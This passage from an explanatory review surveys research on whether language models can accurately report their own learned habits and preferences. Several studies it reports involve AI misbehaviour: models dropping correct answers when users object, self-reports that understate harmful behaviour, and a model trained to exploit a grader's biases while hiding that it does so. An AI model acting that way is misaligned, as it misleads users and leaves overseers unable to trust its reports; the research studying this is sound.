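A model may therefore be able to report part of what it learned by example, whereas people often misreport the reasons for their behavior. The difference is smaller on tasks like this one, because people also report fairly accurately how much weight they give each attribute when researchers list the attributes for them.

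The ability to report can also lag well behind the skill. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same task to track the Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters during training:

| Training steps | Correlation of choices with the target weights | Correlation of reports with the model's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

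After 1,000 steps, the model's skill was largely tacit in Polanyi's sense, meaning that the model could do more than it could describe. More practice at choosing then enabled it to describe the skill, without any training in doing so. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but did not learn to describe the skill accurately.

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores it early enough in the network for later layers to put it into words. As the larger model's reports improved, its preferences moved to earlier layers. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a 14-billion-parameter model's 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate.

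Training can also make a model's reports about itself worse. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, fine-tuned a small Llama model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The model avoided all five in about 90% of dishes, up from 4% before training. But when Agarwal asked what it would avoid that a traditional chef would use, it named on average only 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training. A version trained by reinforcement learning named 0.07.

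The training may have suppressed the words more than it hid the rule, since the models also became much less likely to mention the banned ingredients when describing what a professional chef would use. When Agarwal asked one model what it would personally put in a dish, its answers matched its later recipes for 87.8% of the ingredients, compared with 77.4% for a forecast based on how often the model avoided each ingredient. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because listing ingredients is already part of writing a recipe. Such suppression is not inevitable, since the models fine-tuned on Make Me Say could often name the secret word even though a successful manipulator in the game never says it.

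### Habits nobody set out to teach

In all these experiments, researchers trained a model to have one known habit and then asked the model about it. Habits that models pick up in ordinary training are a harder test. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine models, including three of the most advanced, for behaviors such as lying under pressure. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objects. The researchers then asked the models to predict these rates.

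| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

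A model's answers about itself were no better than its answers about AI in general. They were also more flattering. When the model had only a description, they understated harmful behavior by 15 percentage points relative to the general question. The most advanced models did not do detectably better. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text about them. If so, their apparent self-knowledge comes largely from explicit descriptions, just as people explain their own behavior using common theories.

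These results are compatible with the successes of Betley and colleagues. Fine-tuning a model to always take risks shifts it in one direction, and that shift can also change how it describes itself. The tendency to give in to an objection varies from subject to subject, so there may be no single shift for the model to describe. Most social skill probably resembles this tendency more than it resembles risk-taking.

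A model that describes its behavior poorly may still have the information needed to describe it well. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 models of all sizes tested described habits instilled by fine-tuning less than 10% of the time. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to get many fine-tuned models to describe habits the researchers already knew. With the adapter added, 14-billion-parameter models correctly described habits that were not in its training data 77% of the time.

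The adapter worked less well on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader and to hide that it was doing so. The model disclosed 16 of its 52 habits, up from two, but never stated that it was trying to get high scores.

These methods are also sensitive to details of training. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) compares Shenoy and colleagues' adapter with a newer method in eight settings. The newer method reported the right behavior 66% of the time on average, and the adapter 39%. The adapter went from near-perfect to almost useless at reporting a habit of inserting French into answers when the researchers changed only the technical settings used to instill the habit. In a setting with no planted habit, it usually reported one anyway.

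### Whether a correct report reflects the cause

Even a model's accurate report may have little to do with what drives its behavior. Fine-tuning could make a model take risks and separately make it call itself risk-seeking, without the tendency causing the description. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this causal bypassing. They compare it to someone correctly saying that they are using a common mental shortcut, but only because they have read that most people use it. Betley and colleagues acknowledged that their results could not rule out a common cause of the behavior and the report.

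If a model has merely stored the statement that it takes risks, it may keep producing that statement in a new situation where it acts cautiously. A report that depends on the tendency itself should change when the tendency does.

Lindsey argues that models must use privileged access to their own internals to report a habit like risk-taking, since nothing in the prompt mentions it. He also sees it as a sign of introspection that one fixed set of added numbers can produce both the habit and the report. But those numbers could instead push a model toward the idea of risk, which could affect its choices and its vocabulary separately. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add that a report can depend on a model's internal state without the model monitoring that state. For example, judging whether a film review is positive depends on internal states but isn't considered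 introspection.

Atkinson and colleagues looked directly for a shared cause of choosing and reporting. They made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences, then estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to each task. The patterns of contributions for the two tasks had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means identical. They then switched on only the weights that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many of these weights as the others to recover the same share of the effect.

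This suggests that accurate reports often draw on the same stored preferences as the choices, but does not show that the model monitors itself while choosing. The two groups also overlapped, so the method cannot determine whether a particular model's reports draw on those preferences, and some models may have reported accurately in another way. The equivalent test for Make Me Say would be to switch on only the weights that matter most for steering the conversation, then check whether the model can still name its word.
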